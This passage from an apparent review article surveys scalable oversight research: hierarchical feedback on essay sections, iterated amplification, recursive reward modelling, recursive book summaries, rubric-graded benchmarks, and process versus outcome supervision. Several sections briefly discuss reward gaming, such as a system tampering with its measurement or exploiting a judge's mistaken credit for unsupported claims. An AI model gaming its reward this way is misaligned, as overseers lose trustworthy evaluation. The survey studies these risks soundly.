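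The slope is 0.25 when two options are equal, about 0.10 at a difference of two points and about 0.00005 at ten. Where the curve is nearly flat, readers choose almost the same way whether the difference is ten points or a thousand, so it is hard to infer the size of the difference from their choices. The error bound grows as the lowest slope shrinks, so a weight of 2,000 points could make the guarantee useless for any realistic number of comparisons. Asking separately whether each section reaches its subgoal might avoid the problem, but the proof uses a different method.

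The algorithm for comparisons also uses a simulator to predict what each policy will produce. Simulation is easy for text, because adding a word to an essay has a known result, but much harder for an agent that acts in the world.

### Testing the assumptions on an essay

#### Subgoals that the agent can't always reach

The proofs assume that for every instruction, some sub-policy reaches the subgoal every time. An instruction from the upper level might be to write 200 words showing that a land tax could replace the income tax. No sub-policy can do this if the claim is false, or if it is true but impossible to establish in 200 words.

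If no sub-policy can reach the subgoal, the penalty for missing it should eventually stop the upper level from choosing it. But if the best sub-policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the misses still lower the upper level's estimate by at least 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 points, which is the maximum score for a section. The algorithm may therefore stop choosing an ambitious argument that usually works.

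#### A poor set of subgoals

Regret compares the agent only with policies that follow the goal function, so an agent can have no regret and still write a bad essay. If the goal function offers only arguments in favour of a land tax, the agent might learn to choose and write them perfectly, but the essay would never answer an objection.

Yan and Lipton show that people can supply several goal functions and let another algorithm find the best one. At least one still has to be good, and trying each one requires feedback. An earlier paper, *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gives examples of tasks that seem compatible with a hierarchy, yet relying on the hierarchy causes a loss on the order of the whole horizon. So being able to divide an essay into sections does not show that the division is good.

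#### Sound sections that contradict each other

The model adds up rewards over steps, but the quality of an essay also depends on how its parts fit together. Suppose the second argument is that a land tax can't raise rents, because the supply of land is fixed, and the fourth is that the tax will raise rents and so discourage tenants from wasting space. Each follows from its own premises, and a judge who reads them separately gives each 160 points. If the other three sections also get 160, the essay scores 800, although a careful reader of the whole would reject it.

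The mathematics allows a better score, because the reward for a step may depend on the state, which includes the essay so far. The judge could therefore mark the fourth argument down for contradicting the second, but would have to know what the second argument was. By the end of the fourth section the essay is 800 words long, four times what the judge can reliably evaluate, so a judge who keeps to the limit will miss the contradiction.

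A short summary of the earlier sections might help, and the model seems to need something like it anyway. In the proof, a subgoal is a single state. If the state were the exact text of the essay, only one wording of each argument would reach the subgoal, and the sub-policy could not choose its words. The state could instead be a list of the essay's arguments. Then the value of later sections may depend only on the list. A list with the entries "effect on rents" and "effect on tenants" would hide the contradiction, while a list of every claim could grow too long for the judge to check.

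#### A judge who is wrong about short pieces

Small errors in the scores cause limited loss because the total error is at most the sum of the errors on the sections. If the judge's score for each of the five sections is off by at most 10 points, the total is off by at most 50, and the policy that looks best is at most 100 points worse than the best policy. More feedback doesn't remove this loss if the errors are systematic.

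Errors about subgoals are much more dangerous. The bonus for completing an argument is worth at least 2,000 points, ten times the highest possible score for the section itself. A section might state confidently, without explaining why, that landlords can't pass the tax on to tenants. If the judge mistakes this for a complete argument, the sub-policy earns more from the mistake than it could from any improvement in its writing.

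The model also assumes that length is the only obstacle to good judgement. Shortening a section doesn't help if its evidence is slow to check or if experts misread it. The proof can't show whether people judge parts better than wholes, so that has to be tested in experiments with people.

### Work since 2024

Yan and Lipton report no experiments in their main text, and the paper's checklist describes it as a theory paper. No later work appears to have tested their algorithms or extended their proofs. The most closely related theory comes from a separate line of research that Du and colleagues began. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended that research to tasks with very many possible states. Neither group discusses Yan and Lipton's paper as related work.

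Both papers also support short pieces for a reason that applies even if the judge has unlimited patience. When the judge gives only a thumbs up or down, dividing a trajectory into more segments reduces regret exponentially, because a verdict on a very long stretch of work is often predictable and therefore provides little information. Liu and colleagues also allowed segments of different lengths, chosen to suit the trajectory, but equal segments had the best guarantee in their analysis. This is mildly encouraging for an essay with five sections of equal length, although their model has no subgoals and no limit on what the judge can read.

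The closest experimental counterpart is *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026), which divides long texts into segments by meaning and gives feedback on each segment during training. This improved text quality and training efficiency at comparable budgets across Qwen and Llama models. The result suggests that feedback on sections is practical, but it doesn't show that losses add up as the theorem predicts. Testing that would require comparing the scores of separate sections with reliable judgements of whole texts.

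The pattern may be less orderly in practice. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, describes the loss of coherence as bimodal, with runs tending to cluster around two outcomes instead of degrading smoothly. Small independent losses that add up would normally produce a single cluster. The survey also finds no experimentally confirmed general theory of long-horizon failure.

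## The case for human feedback on a tree of subtasks

A judge who can read only 200 words at a time could still assess a long essay if reliable assistants read the rest and reported on it. Since 2018, researchers have proposed using AI systems that people have already trained on easier work as these assistants. The task then forms a tree, with the whole task at the top and ever smaller parts below. People answer or judge each part using results from the level beneath.

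### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training loop for questions that no person can answer or judge alone. They call it iterated amplification:

1. A person receives a question and asks a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. The current model answers it, and the person asks further subquestions, up to a fixed number.
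3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give the combined answer when it sees only the original question.

The loop then repeats with the improved model. At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model learns to copy those answers, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns to answer too. If every question splits into three, ten rounds correspond to a tree with 59,049 questions at the bottom, although the person handles only one split at a time. Each round requires only that a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues think even a 10 per cent advantage would be enough.

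To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and then produces the training examples. Imitating these steps is a simpler skill than answering the questions, so it should take far less human data to learn.

People's aims enter the method through how they split questions and combine answers, rather than through a separate reward. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, a person might ask copies of the model about usefulness, costs and risks, then decide how much extra cost a shorter journey justifies. The model learns this trade-off along with the facts, without anyone having to wait ten years to see which design works better.

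Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. One resembles repeatedly shuffling 64 cards in the same way. The model sees where one shuffle sends each card and must work out where a given card will be after, say, 20 shuffles. The question splits into finding the card's position after ten shuffles, then finding where ten more shuffles send a card from that position. The model learned the five problems almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 example splits per problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

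These results show that the loop can work without an answer key when the splits are good. But a hand-written program took the person's place, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks. The experiments also always supplied correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends a card. An economist who misreads a basic statistic would put an error at the bottom of the tree, and the experiments did not test the effect of such errors.

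After training, the model answers directly, without the tree of subtasks. This makes it faster, and it may find a better method than the one people used to split the question. But people who receive its answer can no longer check the intermediate answers.

### Recursive reward modelling

In these experiments the model learned by imitating answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes a version, called recursive reward modelling, in which people judge the model's work instead. They first train an agent on a task that they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on. Unlike a worker in a feudal hierarchy, which does part of the task, each assisting agent does part of the judging.

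The paper's main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Scoring each draft would require someone to read the whole book, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it, so people can train the assistants with ordinary feedback. For the land-tax essay, one assistant might check whether the cited works support the claims, and another might list the assumptions behind the estimated revenue.

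Like Sun and colleagues' reward model, the scheme depends on outputs being easier to judge than to produce. The paper notes that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it. It suggests also asking for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to check than to produce.

An analogy with logic suggests how far the method could extend. Ordinary reward modelling resembles solving

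∃x φ(x),

where the agent looks for a piece of work x that passes the person's test φ. With an assistant, the problem becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

which asks for work that passes whatever y the assistant produces in response. Each further assistant adds another "there exists" or "for all", and a finite number of these can express nearly every formal statement that mathematicians care about. In the analogy the person always applies φ correctly, however, so it has no bearing on judges who are systematically wrong.

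The parts of the evaluation must also cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the land-tax essay answers objections, training may produce essays that ignore them to score higher on the parts that are checked. The paper suggests that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions. It leaves open whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next agent. The question matters more with each level, because people leave more of the judging to assistants.

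### Summaries of whole novels

The 2018 paper presents recursive reward modelling as an untested research direction. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI later tried a simple form of both schemes in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), training versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels. Their labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as a single subtask took.

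A fixed program split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarize again, and repeated this until one summary remained, usually at the fourth level. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level as context on the story so far.

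The researchers used the standard method for human feedback, collecting example summaries first and then comparisons between summaries. At the bottom level, labellers judged pairs of summaries against a passage from the book. At higher levels, they saw only the joined summaries from the level below and judged whether the new summary was faithful to them.

Training started with the opening passages of each book, then expanded to the second-level summary that covers them and later to the rest of the tree. Wu and colleagues call these passages and that summary the first subtree.

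For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, later than the text the model was trained on. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 per cent a 5, ratings that human summaries sometimes received too. But on average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. These ratings are unusually good evidence because the labellers had read the books in full.

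Models trained only on the first subtree did about as well as models trained on the full tree. This could reduce the cost of collecting feedback, since feedback on the opening of a book was enough to teach a model to summarize all of it. But feedback on the higher levels, where the model has to put the story together, brought no clear benefit. One of the largest models got worse after further training on the full tree. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug.

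#### How errors reach the top

Summaries of whole books received much lower ratings than summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from each level of the tree to the next. In one passage of "Pride and Prejudice", a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model was given too little of the chapter to make this clear and wrote that he had proposed marriage.

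Feedback at the next level could make this worse. A labeller who sees only the summaries would reasonably consider a marriage proposal important and prefer a chapter summary that mentions it. The labeller would then reward the model for repeating a mistake, even while following the instructions.

Omissions also build up. If each level keeps an important detail 80 per cent of the time, the detail survives four levels only 41 per cent of the time. Some themes, such as a growing resentment that shows only in small remarks throughout a novel, may be lost at the first level. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir "A Promised Land" did not mention that he became president. The summaries also tended to read like lists of events.

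Yan and Lipton's proof avoids this kind of compounding with a large bonus for reaching subgoals, but the summary tree had no such safeguard. Labellers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so human feedback became less reliable towards the top of the tree, where it covered the most text.

Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to judge each summary against the book and use the lower summaries only as an aid. This would be closer to recursive reward modelling, and a labeller who doubted the marriage proposal could have checked the book. They decided against this partly because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. The tree still makes errors easier to trace, because a person can follow a suspicious claim down to the passage it came from.

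### Judging the process instead of the outcome

Each summary in this experiment earned a reward only for its own quality, not for the quality of the book's final summary. Supporters of process-based systems see this as a safety advantage as well as a way to save time. A process-based system is made of parts whose roles people understand, and its developers judge each part by how well it performs its role. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts together to raise a score for the final result.

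One argument for judging the process is that the results of many important tasks come too late or never become clear. Nobody can give a policy adviser thousands of rounds of feedback based on how the economy fared a decade later. But people can give feedback on short tasks, such as finding relevant studies or checking whether a study's method was sound. If long tasks reduce to short ones, AI can help with policy and research as much as with goals that are quick to measure, such as persuading people to click on something.

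The other argument is about incentives. Training on outcomes favours whatever raises the measured result, and a very capable system might find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the job. If an assistant is rewarded only for how well it checks an essay's citations, it gains nothing by making readers like the essay. The same reasoning supports rewarding each step of a mathematical solution instead of the final answer.

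Giving a part a sensible name doesn't ensure that it does what the name suggests. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. Training optimizes all of the program's components together, so this one can contain anything that helps the program win, whether or not it corresponds to a real position. HiPER's subgoals have a similar weakness, because training credits them for the expected success of the whole task.

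Supporters of process-based systems concede that joint training almost always does better on any single measure. It displaced more structured systems in image recognition and language processing, and commercial pressure could displace them in other fields too. Supporters hope that developers will have good process-based alternatives ready if outcome-based systems start to cause serious trouble.

Critics doubt that building complex systems from parts makes them easier to understand. People who know what a system learned to achieve, and in what surroundings, may predict its failures better than those of a program with thousands of lines of hand-written rules. It is probably also easier to search automatically for inputs that make a trained system fail, and then to guard against them. On this view, people should spend their limited time specifying the desired outcome better rather than supervising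 a complicated process.

This objection is strongest where people can state and check the outcome, as with software that has to pass a set of tests, and weaker for the land-tax essay, which has no such test. Training on outcomes is also risky, because a system that does well in familiar conditions may behave differently in new ones. But people still need to check outcomes when they supervise the process. Wu and colleagues could measure how much their summaries lost at higher levels of the tree only because people read 40 whole books.

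### Grades built from small criteria

More recent research uses trees to grade finished work. Graders split the overall verdict into many small criteria, each of which the work either passes or fails, and calculate a score from the results.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its original authors to divide a successful replication into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper. Each requirement above the bottom level receives a weighted average of the scores below it:

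score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where the weights w reflect importance, not difficulty.

Splitting the verdict into smaller judgements made each one easier but did not reduce the total work, so Starace and colleagues gave the grading to a language model. To test it, they graded attempts at five papers by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the human grades on 83 per cent of criteria, averaged across papers, compared with 48 per cent for random grading. It cost about $66 per attempt. They expect automated judges to improve, but also want them tested on work designed to fool them.

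Even if such errors were random, they would make bad work look better and good work look worse, and averaging over hundreds of criteria wouldn't correct this. Suppose a judge is wrong on 17 per cent of criteria, equally often on those the work passes and those it fails. Work that deserves 20 per cent would then receive about 30 per cent on average, and work that deserves 80 per cent would receive about 70.

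*Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses a stricter rule to grade answers to 130 web-search tasks, such as finding five pieces of furniture that meet a list of requirements. It marks some criteria as critical. The score at each point in the tree is

- 0 if any critical criterion below it is not fully met
- otherwise, the average of the non-critical criteria, or 1 if there are none.

Suppose an essay is scored on whether each of its five arguments is sound, with a critical criterion that every quotation is genuine. If four arguments are sound, the essay scores 80 per cent when every quotation is genuine and zero when any is invented. A simple average of all six criteria would give 83 and 67 per cent. The stricter rule suits work in which one failure spoils the rest.

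It also makes individual grading errors more harmful. To check the automated judges, a person graded 720 criteria by hand and disagreed with them on 35, or about 5 per cent. That person then reviewed the 35 cases with a developer of the judges, and they concluded that the human grade was wrong in 27. Of the other eight, seven were errors by the automated judges and one involved sources that gave different years. *Mind2Web 2* therefore reports that the judges were correct 99 per cent of the time.

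This figure may be somewhat too high. The review covered only disagreements, so it could not find cases where the person and the judge made the same mistake, and the reviewer had built such judges before. Still, it is evidence that people make mistakes even on small, concrete criteria. The average task has 34 criteria. If errors were independent, the automated judges would make at least one mistake on 28 per cent of answers with that many criteria, and a person with the evaluator's error rate would do so on 73 per cent.

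Both benchmarks also depend on someone knowing in advance what good work must contain. *PaperBench* could ask the scientists who had already obtained the results, but each set of criteria still took several weeks. *Mind2Web 2* chose tasks with clear requirements and spent more than 1,000 hours on the tasks and their graders. A complete list of criteria would be much harder to write for an original piece of research or an essay on land taxes, even if people could judge every item on it.

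An incomplete list matters more when a system trains on the grades than when people only use them to measure its progress. *Mind2Web 2* kept the graders for 120 of its 130 tasks private, partly to stop developers from using them as rewards in reinforcement learning.

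## Whether a score for the whole can teach the steps

A verdict on a whole task reveals less about each step as the task gets longer. Suppose that a task succeeds only if every step is right, and that a system has two ways of doing one of the steps. One way is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent. The system gets each of the other steps right 95 per cent of the time. To detect the difference with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, each way needs roughly

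n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates that the judge observes.

A judge who marks the step itself sees success rates of 95 and 85 per cent for the two ways of doing it, and needs about 140 trials of each to tell them apart. A judge who marks only the outcome of a ten-step task sees rates of 60 and 54 per cent, because at least one of the other nine steps often fails, and needs about 970 trials of each. With 50 steps, the rates fall to 7.7 and 6.9 per cent, and the judge needs about 16,000.

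Labelling steps doesn't always take fewer judgments than scoring outcomes, though. If nobody knows in advance which step to examine, the judge has to mark them all. For each way being compared, that means 1,400 marks for the ten-step task, more than the 970 outcomes, and 7,000 for the 50-step task, fewer than the 16,000 outcomes. The number of outcomes needed also depends on how reliable the other steps are. If they were right 99 per cent of the time, the 50-step comparison would need only about 1,040 outcomes. Outcomes are therefore least informative when the learner is still making many mistakes.

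These figures concern credit assignment and assume that every verdict is correct. If the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, the 50-step comparison needs about 50,000 trials instead of 16,000. If the judge is consistently biased, more trials won't correct the error. Most research on outcome and process supervision studies credit assignment using tasks with an answer key, so it doesn't test whether people can give correct verdicts.

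### Early experiments in mathematics

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. One version learned by reinforcement learning from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The two gave wrong answers about equally often, in 23.5 and 22.3 per cent of cases. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8 per cent from the outcome-trained version contained faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4 per cent from the imitation-trained version.

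Reward models made the difference much smaller. Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model on final answers and another on people's marks for each step, then used each to choose among many solutions from the model trained by imitation. Final-answer errors fell to 14.8 per cent with the first reward model and 14.1 per cent with the second, and the share of right answers with faulty reasoning fell to 4.4 and 3.5 per cent. The first reward model's scores matched people's step marks 85 per cent of the time and its own training labels 77 per cent of the time, so it had learned something about the steps from final answers alone.

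Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used harder competition problems. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers then had reward models choose from up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems. The model trained on step labels chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the model trained on final answers and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. However, the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the step labels.

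A smaller experiment corrected this and helped to separate the problem of credit assignment from that of judging the outcome poorly. The large step-trained reward model replaced human markers and supervised smaller reward models in three ways. Some received a label for every step, some received a single verdict on whether all the steps were right, and the rest learned only whether the final answer was right. The single verdict worked better than the answer check, which overlooks bad reasoning behind right answers, so this part of the gap comes from poor judgement of the outcome. Step labels worked better still, although they came from the same marker as the single verdict, so the rest of the gap comes from credit assignment.

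Both experiments used older models, and developers have since made more use of outcomes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes how DeepSeek-R1 learned long chains of reasoning from rewards for correct answers. The model's solutions to problems from one hard competition average about 23,000 tokens. The usual algorithm gives every token in an attempt the same credit, which Zhang calls a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter attempts. So a model can learn a great deal from outcomes when an answer key supplies them, even with very simple credit assignment.

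### When totals are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* argues that any disadvantage of outcome supervision probably comes from the algorithms in use, not from a lack of information in the data. In its main theorem, a learner has n attempts by an existing policy. It sees every step but receives only the total reward R for each attempt. It then looks for a function r that assigns points to steps so that the sums match the totals, by minimizing

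[r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R]²

added up over all attempts, where H is the number of steps. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use these points. When the learner uses them to predict how well a new policy will do, the error is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n),

where N is the number of candidate functions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the old policy did.

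Suppose the old policy chose at random between two options at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, C is 2. The corresponding ratio for the whole sequence of choices is over a million. Simpler analyses of learning from totals depend on that larger ratio, and the theorem's main achievement is to replace it with the much smaller C.

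This is surprising, because errors can cancel in a total. A function might give the beginning of an attempt too many points and the end too few, and still match R. But different beginnings can lead to the same situation, and different endings can follow it. If the errors on those beginnings varied, the same ending couldn't cancel all of them, and some totals wouldn't match. So if the fit is good, all beginnings that lead to the same situation must have nearly the same error, which the endings then cancel for the new policy too.

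The learned points don't have to be correct for each step. If every essay has an introduction and a conclusion, a function can overrate all introductions by ten points, underrate all conclusions by ten and still predict every total perfectly. These errors do no harm when choosing a policy, but the points won't help a person who wants to know which part of an essay is weak. The theorem also ignores factors that grow only as a power of the number of steps. The amount of data needed to guarantee a given error grows with the cube of that number, so 50 steps may take 125 times as many attempts as ten.

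#### Step scores from repeated attempts

Some systems can restart a task from any point and see how often it succeeds from there, which lets developers turn outcomes into scores for individual steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that the choice of score matters. The safe choice is the advantage, which measures how much a step changes the expected result, while the expected result itself can be misleading.

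Suppose a policy chooses at random between two openings for an essay. The familiar opening leads to success 90 per cent of the time, whatever comes next. After the bold opening, the policy chooses at random between an argument that always succeeds and one that always fails. The expected result is therefore 0.7 at the start, 0.9 after the familiar opening and 0.5 after the bold one. If each step is scored by the expected result after it, the familiar route totals 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the best bold route totals 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so training would favour the familiar route. If each step is scored by the change in expected result, the totals are 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 and −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so training would correctly favour the bold route. HiPER's credit for subgoals also depends on such changes.

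#### Learners that collect their own data

The main theorem applies to a fixed collection of attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that makes its own attempts and sees only their outcomes. The number of attempts its algorithm needs grows with H³ and with a measure of how varied the situations are that different policies reach. If a few typical situations cover everything that any policy might do, the learner can learn from outcomes alone.

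Credit assignment can fail even in a task of only two steps. In one such task, the reward depends on d features of each step. Known algorithms need on the order of d² attempts to reach a given accuracy when each step is rewarded, but the number grows exponentially in d when they see only the outcome.

Chen and colleagues warn against fitting a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration. In the worst case, a mistaken reward model keeps the learner away from the attempts that would expose the mistake, and no amount of data helps. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the values of situations together. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback fits the reward model first, although it usually starts from an already fairly competent policy.

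### When the signal fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, compares long chains of reasoning to a factory line with an inspector only at the end. After each step the work is in some state, such as "sound so far" or "contains an error". Later steps can blur the difference, because sound work may still go wrong and faulty work may recover. Let η be the largest share of a difference that can survive one step, and let Δ² measure how far apart a good and a bad version of step t are immediately afterwards. At the end of H steps, at most η^(H−t)Δ² of that difference is left. Any test that uses only final results then needs at least

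n = (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

of them, where ε is the sum of the test's two error rates.

If η is 0.9 and Δ² is 0.1, a million results aren't enough to reliably evaluate a step more than about 110 steps before the end. If η is 0.7, the limit is about 32 steps. Doubling the number of results extends the 110-step limit by fewer than seven steps.

Running many continuations from the same point doesn't help much either, because they tend to share mistakes. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between a language model's continuations on school mathematics problems, so even an unlimited number of them is worth only about two independent ones. Intermediate checks help far more, and they work best when evenly spaced if every step blurs the difference equally. Four checks would divide the 50-step task from the opening example into stretches of ten steps. Comparing two ways of doing a step in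 the first stretch would then take about 970 trials again, instead of 16,000.

The bound is less worrying if people care only about the result. Suppose each step turns good work bad, or bad work good, 5 per cent of the time, which gives an η of 0.81. After 50 steps, the work is good 50.3 per cent of the time if it started good and 49.7 per cent of the time if it started bad. Detecting this difference would take nearly 150,000 results for each kind of start, but a system that never detects it has a success rate only half a percentage point lower.

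Early steps matter much more if mistakes are permanent. In the opening example, where they are, the better way raises the success rate by a relative 12 per cent, regardless of the task's length. Early steps also matter if people want sound reasoning for its own sake, since an essay can reach a true conclusion from a false premise.

### Whether the theoretical results conflict

The theorem about totals and the bound on final results are both correct under their own assumptions, which differ in several ways.

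| | Theorem about totals | Bound on final results |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Sum of the rewards for all steps | Success or failure, depending on the final state |
| Step label | The reward earned at that step | Whether the step is valid |
| Aim of the learner | A policy with a high total reward | Telling a good version of one step from a bad one |
| Information used | Every step, with the total | Final results only |
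| Coverage by the data | Good | Exponentially worse as the task gets longer |
| Effect of later steps | No particular assumption | Each one blurs earlier differences |

Like the theorem about totals, Yan and Lipton's additive bound treats quality as a sum. How much process supervision adds depends heavily on how a step label is defined. If a task gives a reward only at the end, the rewards for all earlier steps are zero, so process supervision in the theorem's sense is trivially equivalent to outcome supervision. A label for whether each step is valid would still add a lot of information.

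Emadi attributes the different conclusions mainly to coverage, and the opening example supports this. A policy that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake in 7.7 per cent of attempts, while a perfect policy always does, a ratio of 13. For a policy that gets each step right 85 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 3,400, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest for the policies with the most room to improve.

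*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges a similar limit for language models. A language model's state is all the text so far, so the final state contains practically the whole attempt. Covering every step then means covering every possible text, and C may grow exponentially. The theorem fits a robot better, because a robot can reach the same position by many routes.

Losing a guarantee doesn't show that learning is impossible, however, and the bound doesn't rule it out either. Emadi defines outcome supervision so that the learner can read every step, but the proof covers only tests that ignore the steps. A learner that reads them could first find out which late states tend to succeed, then which earlier steps lead to those states, and so on back to the beginning, so no signal would have to carry through all 50 steps at once. The learner would need to recognize when two differently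 worded passages amount to the same state, and a language model may already be good at that. Neither result shows how well such a learner would do, so the question needs experiments.

### Learning to find the first error

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether a language model could learn to mark the steps of a solution when it was rewarded only for judging the final answer. They gave the model a problem and a proposed solution. The model wrote out its reasoning, marked each step as right or wrong, and judged whether the final answer was right. It earned a reward of 1 if its judgement of the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The step marks did not affect the reward, but the researchers expected them to improve because a model that checks the steps carefully should be better at judging the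 answer.

They trained on 3,200 solutions to mathematics problems and, in separate runs, on 2,905 records of agents at work. They tested the models on benchmarks where people had marked the first wrong step. The mathematics score, F1, here combines accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. The agent score is the percentage of cases where the model handles the first error correctly, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable in size.

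| Model | Mathematics, before and after | Agents, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 → 77.7 | 42.5 → 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 → 85.2 | 43.7 → 49.1 |

The better mathematics result beats every model in the comparison trained on step labels, including one with 72 billion parameters. One of those models, trained on the human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, scored only 56.5. It was built on an older model, so its score doesn't show that human labels are worse. Two earlier methods that learn step scores from outcomes without written reasoning are a fairer comparison. They scored 45.3 and 41.5 on the same base model with 197,000 examples.

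Written reasoning seems essential. When Fan and colleagues had the model give its marks without reasoning first, training raised its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Better problem-solving doesn't explain the improvement, because a version of the same model trained to solve problems scored 62.8, slightly below its starting score.

These results are good evidence that a learner can use outcomes to learn to assess steps in mathematics. But the models already scored above 60 before this training, so training on outcomes probably strengthened an ability they mostly had. The step marks are also far from perfect. Two specialists checked 60 of the Instruct model's assessments and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47 and explained it accurately in 38 of those.

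Training on outcomes can even make a model worse at marking individual steps. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at judging final answers, but its ability to find errors rose at first and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut for predicting whether an answer was wrong without locating the error.

### Why agents gain less

A formula from the same paper helps to explain the smaller gains for agents. Measured in bits, the information about the steps that the model's written reasoning must contain is at least

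H(D | R) − h(e) − H(D | Y, R).

Here H(D | R) is the model's uncertainty about the outcome before it reasons, and h(e) is a penalty that depends on its error rate e after reasoning. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the model were told whether every step was right.

Suppose the outcome is initially as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit, and the model ends up with an error rate of 10 per cent, which subtracts 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing whether each step is right almost determines whether the answer is right, so the last term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least about 0.53 bits of information about the steps. For an agent, knowing whether each step is right might predict the outcome only 80 per cent of the time. The last term is then 0.72 bits and the total is negative, so the formula does not guarantee that the reasoning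 contains any information about the steps.

The connection is weaker for agents because they often fail without taking any clearly wrong step. An agent may stop searching too soon, spend its time on something useless, or fail to look up a fact it needs. Feedback on the outcome then doesn't direct the model to a specific error. The gains for agents were also uneven. A third model, Qwen3-8B, improved by 17.2 points on one group of tasks and got 3.2 points worse on another.

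Zhang also notes that an agent may take more than 100 turns. If all of them share one score, a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of good decisions after it. Zhang adds that the record may leave out something that affected the result.

Suppose an agent retries a payment only when a warning light shows that the first try failed. The record omits the warning light, and every order goes through. Retrying may be necessary in those cases. Or the shop may retry failed payments itself, and an agent that retried without the warning would charge the customer twice. Both possibilities would produce the same records, so no method that uses only the records can tell whether retrying helps on average. Developers can find out by restoring the same situation and testing both retrying and not retrying, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible after a real payment.

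### Wrong answers with mostly right steps

The experiments so far assume that someone knows the right outcome. He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, asked what happens when supervisors often get hard problems wrong but do better on parts of those problems. They took about 42,000 hard mathematics problems with correct worked solutions and used a language model to split each one into two or three subtasks. They then replaced a chosen share of the solutions with ones that ended in a wrong answer, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the resulting solutions. Because each subtask came from one of the hard problems, training on subtasks covered the same material as training on whole problems.

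Imitating solutions to whole problems worked better than imitating solutions to subtasks on all five tests. On competition problems, accuracy was about 11 percentage points higher after training on whole solutions, 90 per cent of which had wrong answers, than after training on subtask solutions, 10 per cent of which did. On several tests, training on the mostly wrong whole solutions also worked better than training on subtask solutions without any errors. One likely reason is that the tests require long solutions. In a small sample, whole solutions averaged 13 steps and subtask solutions averaged six.

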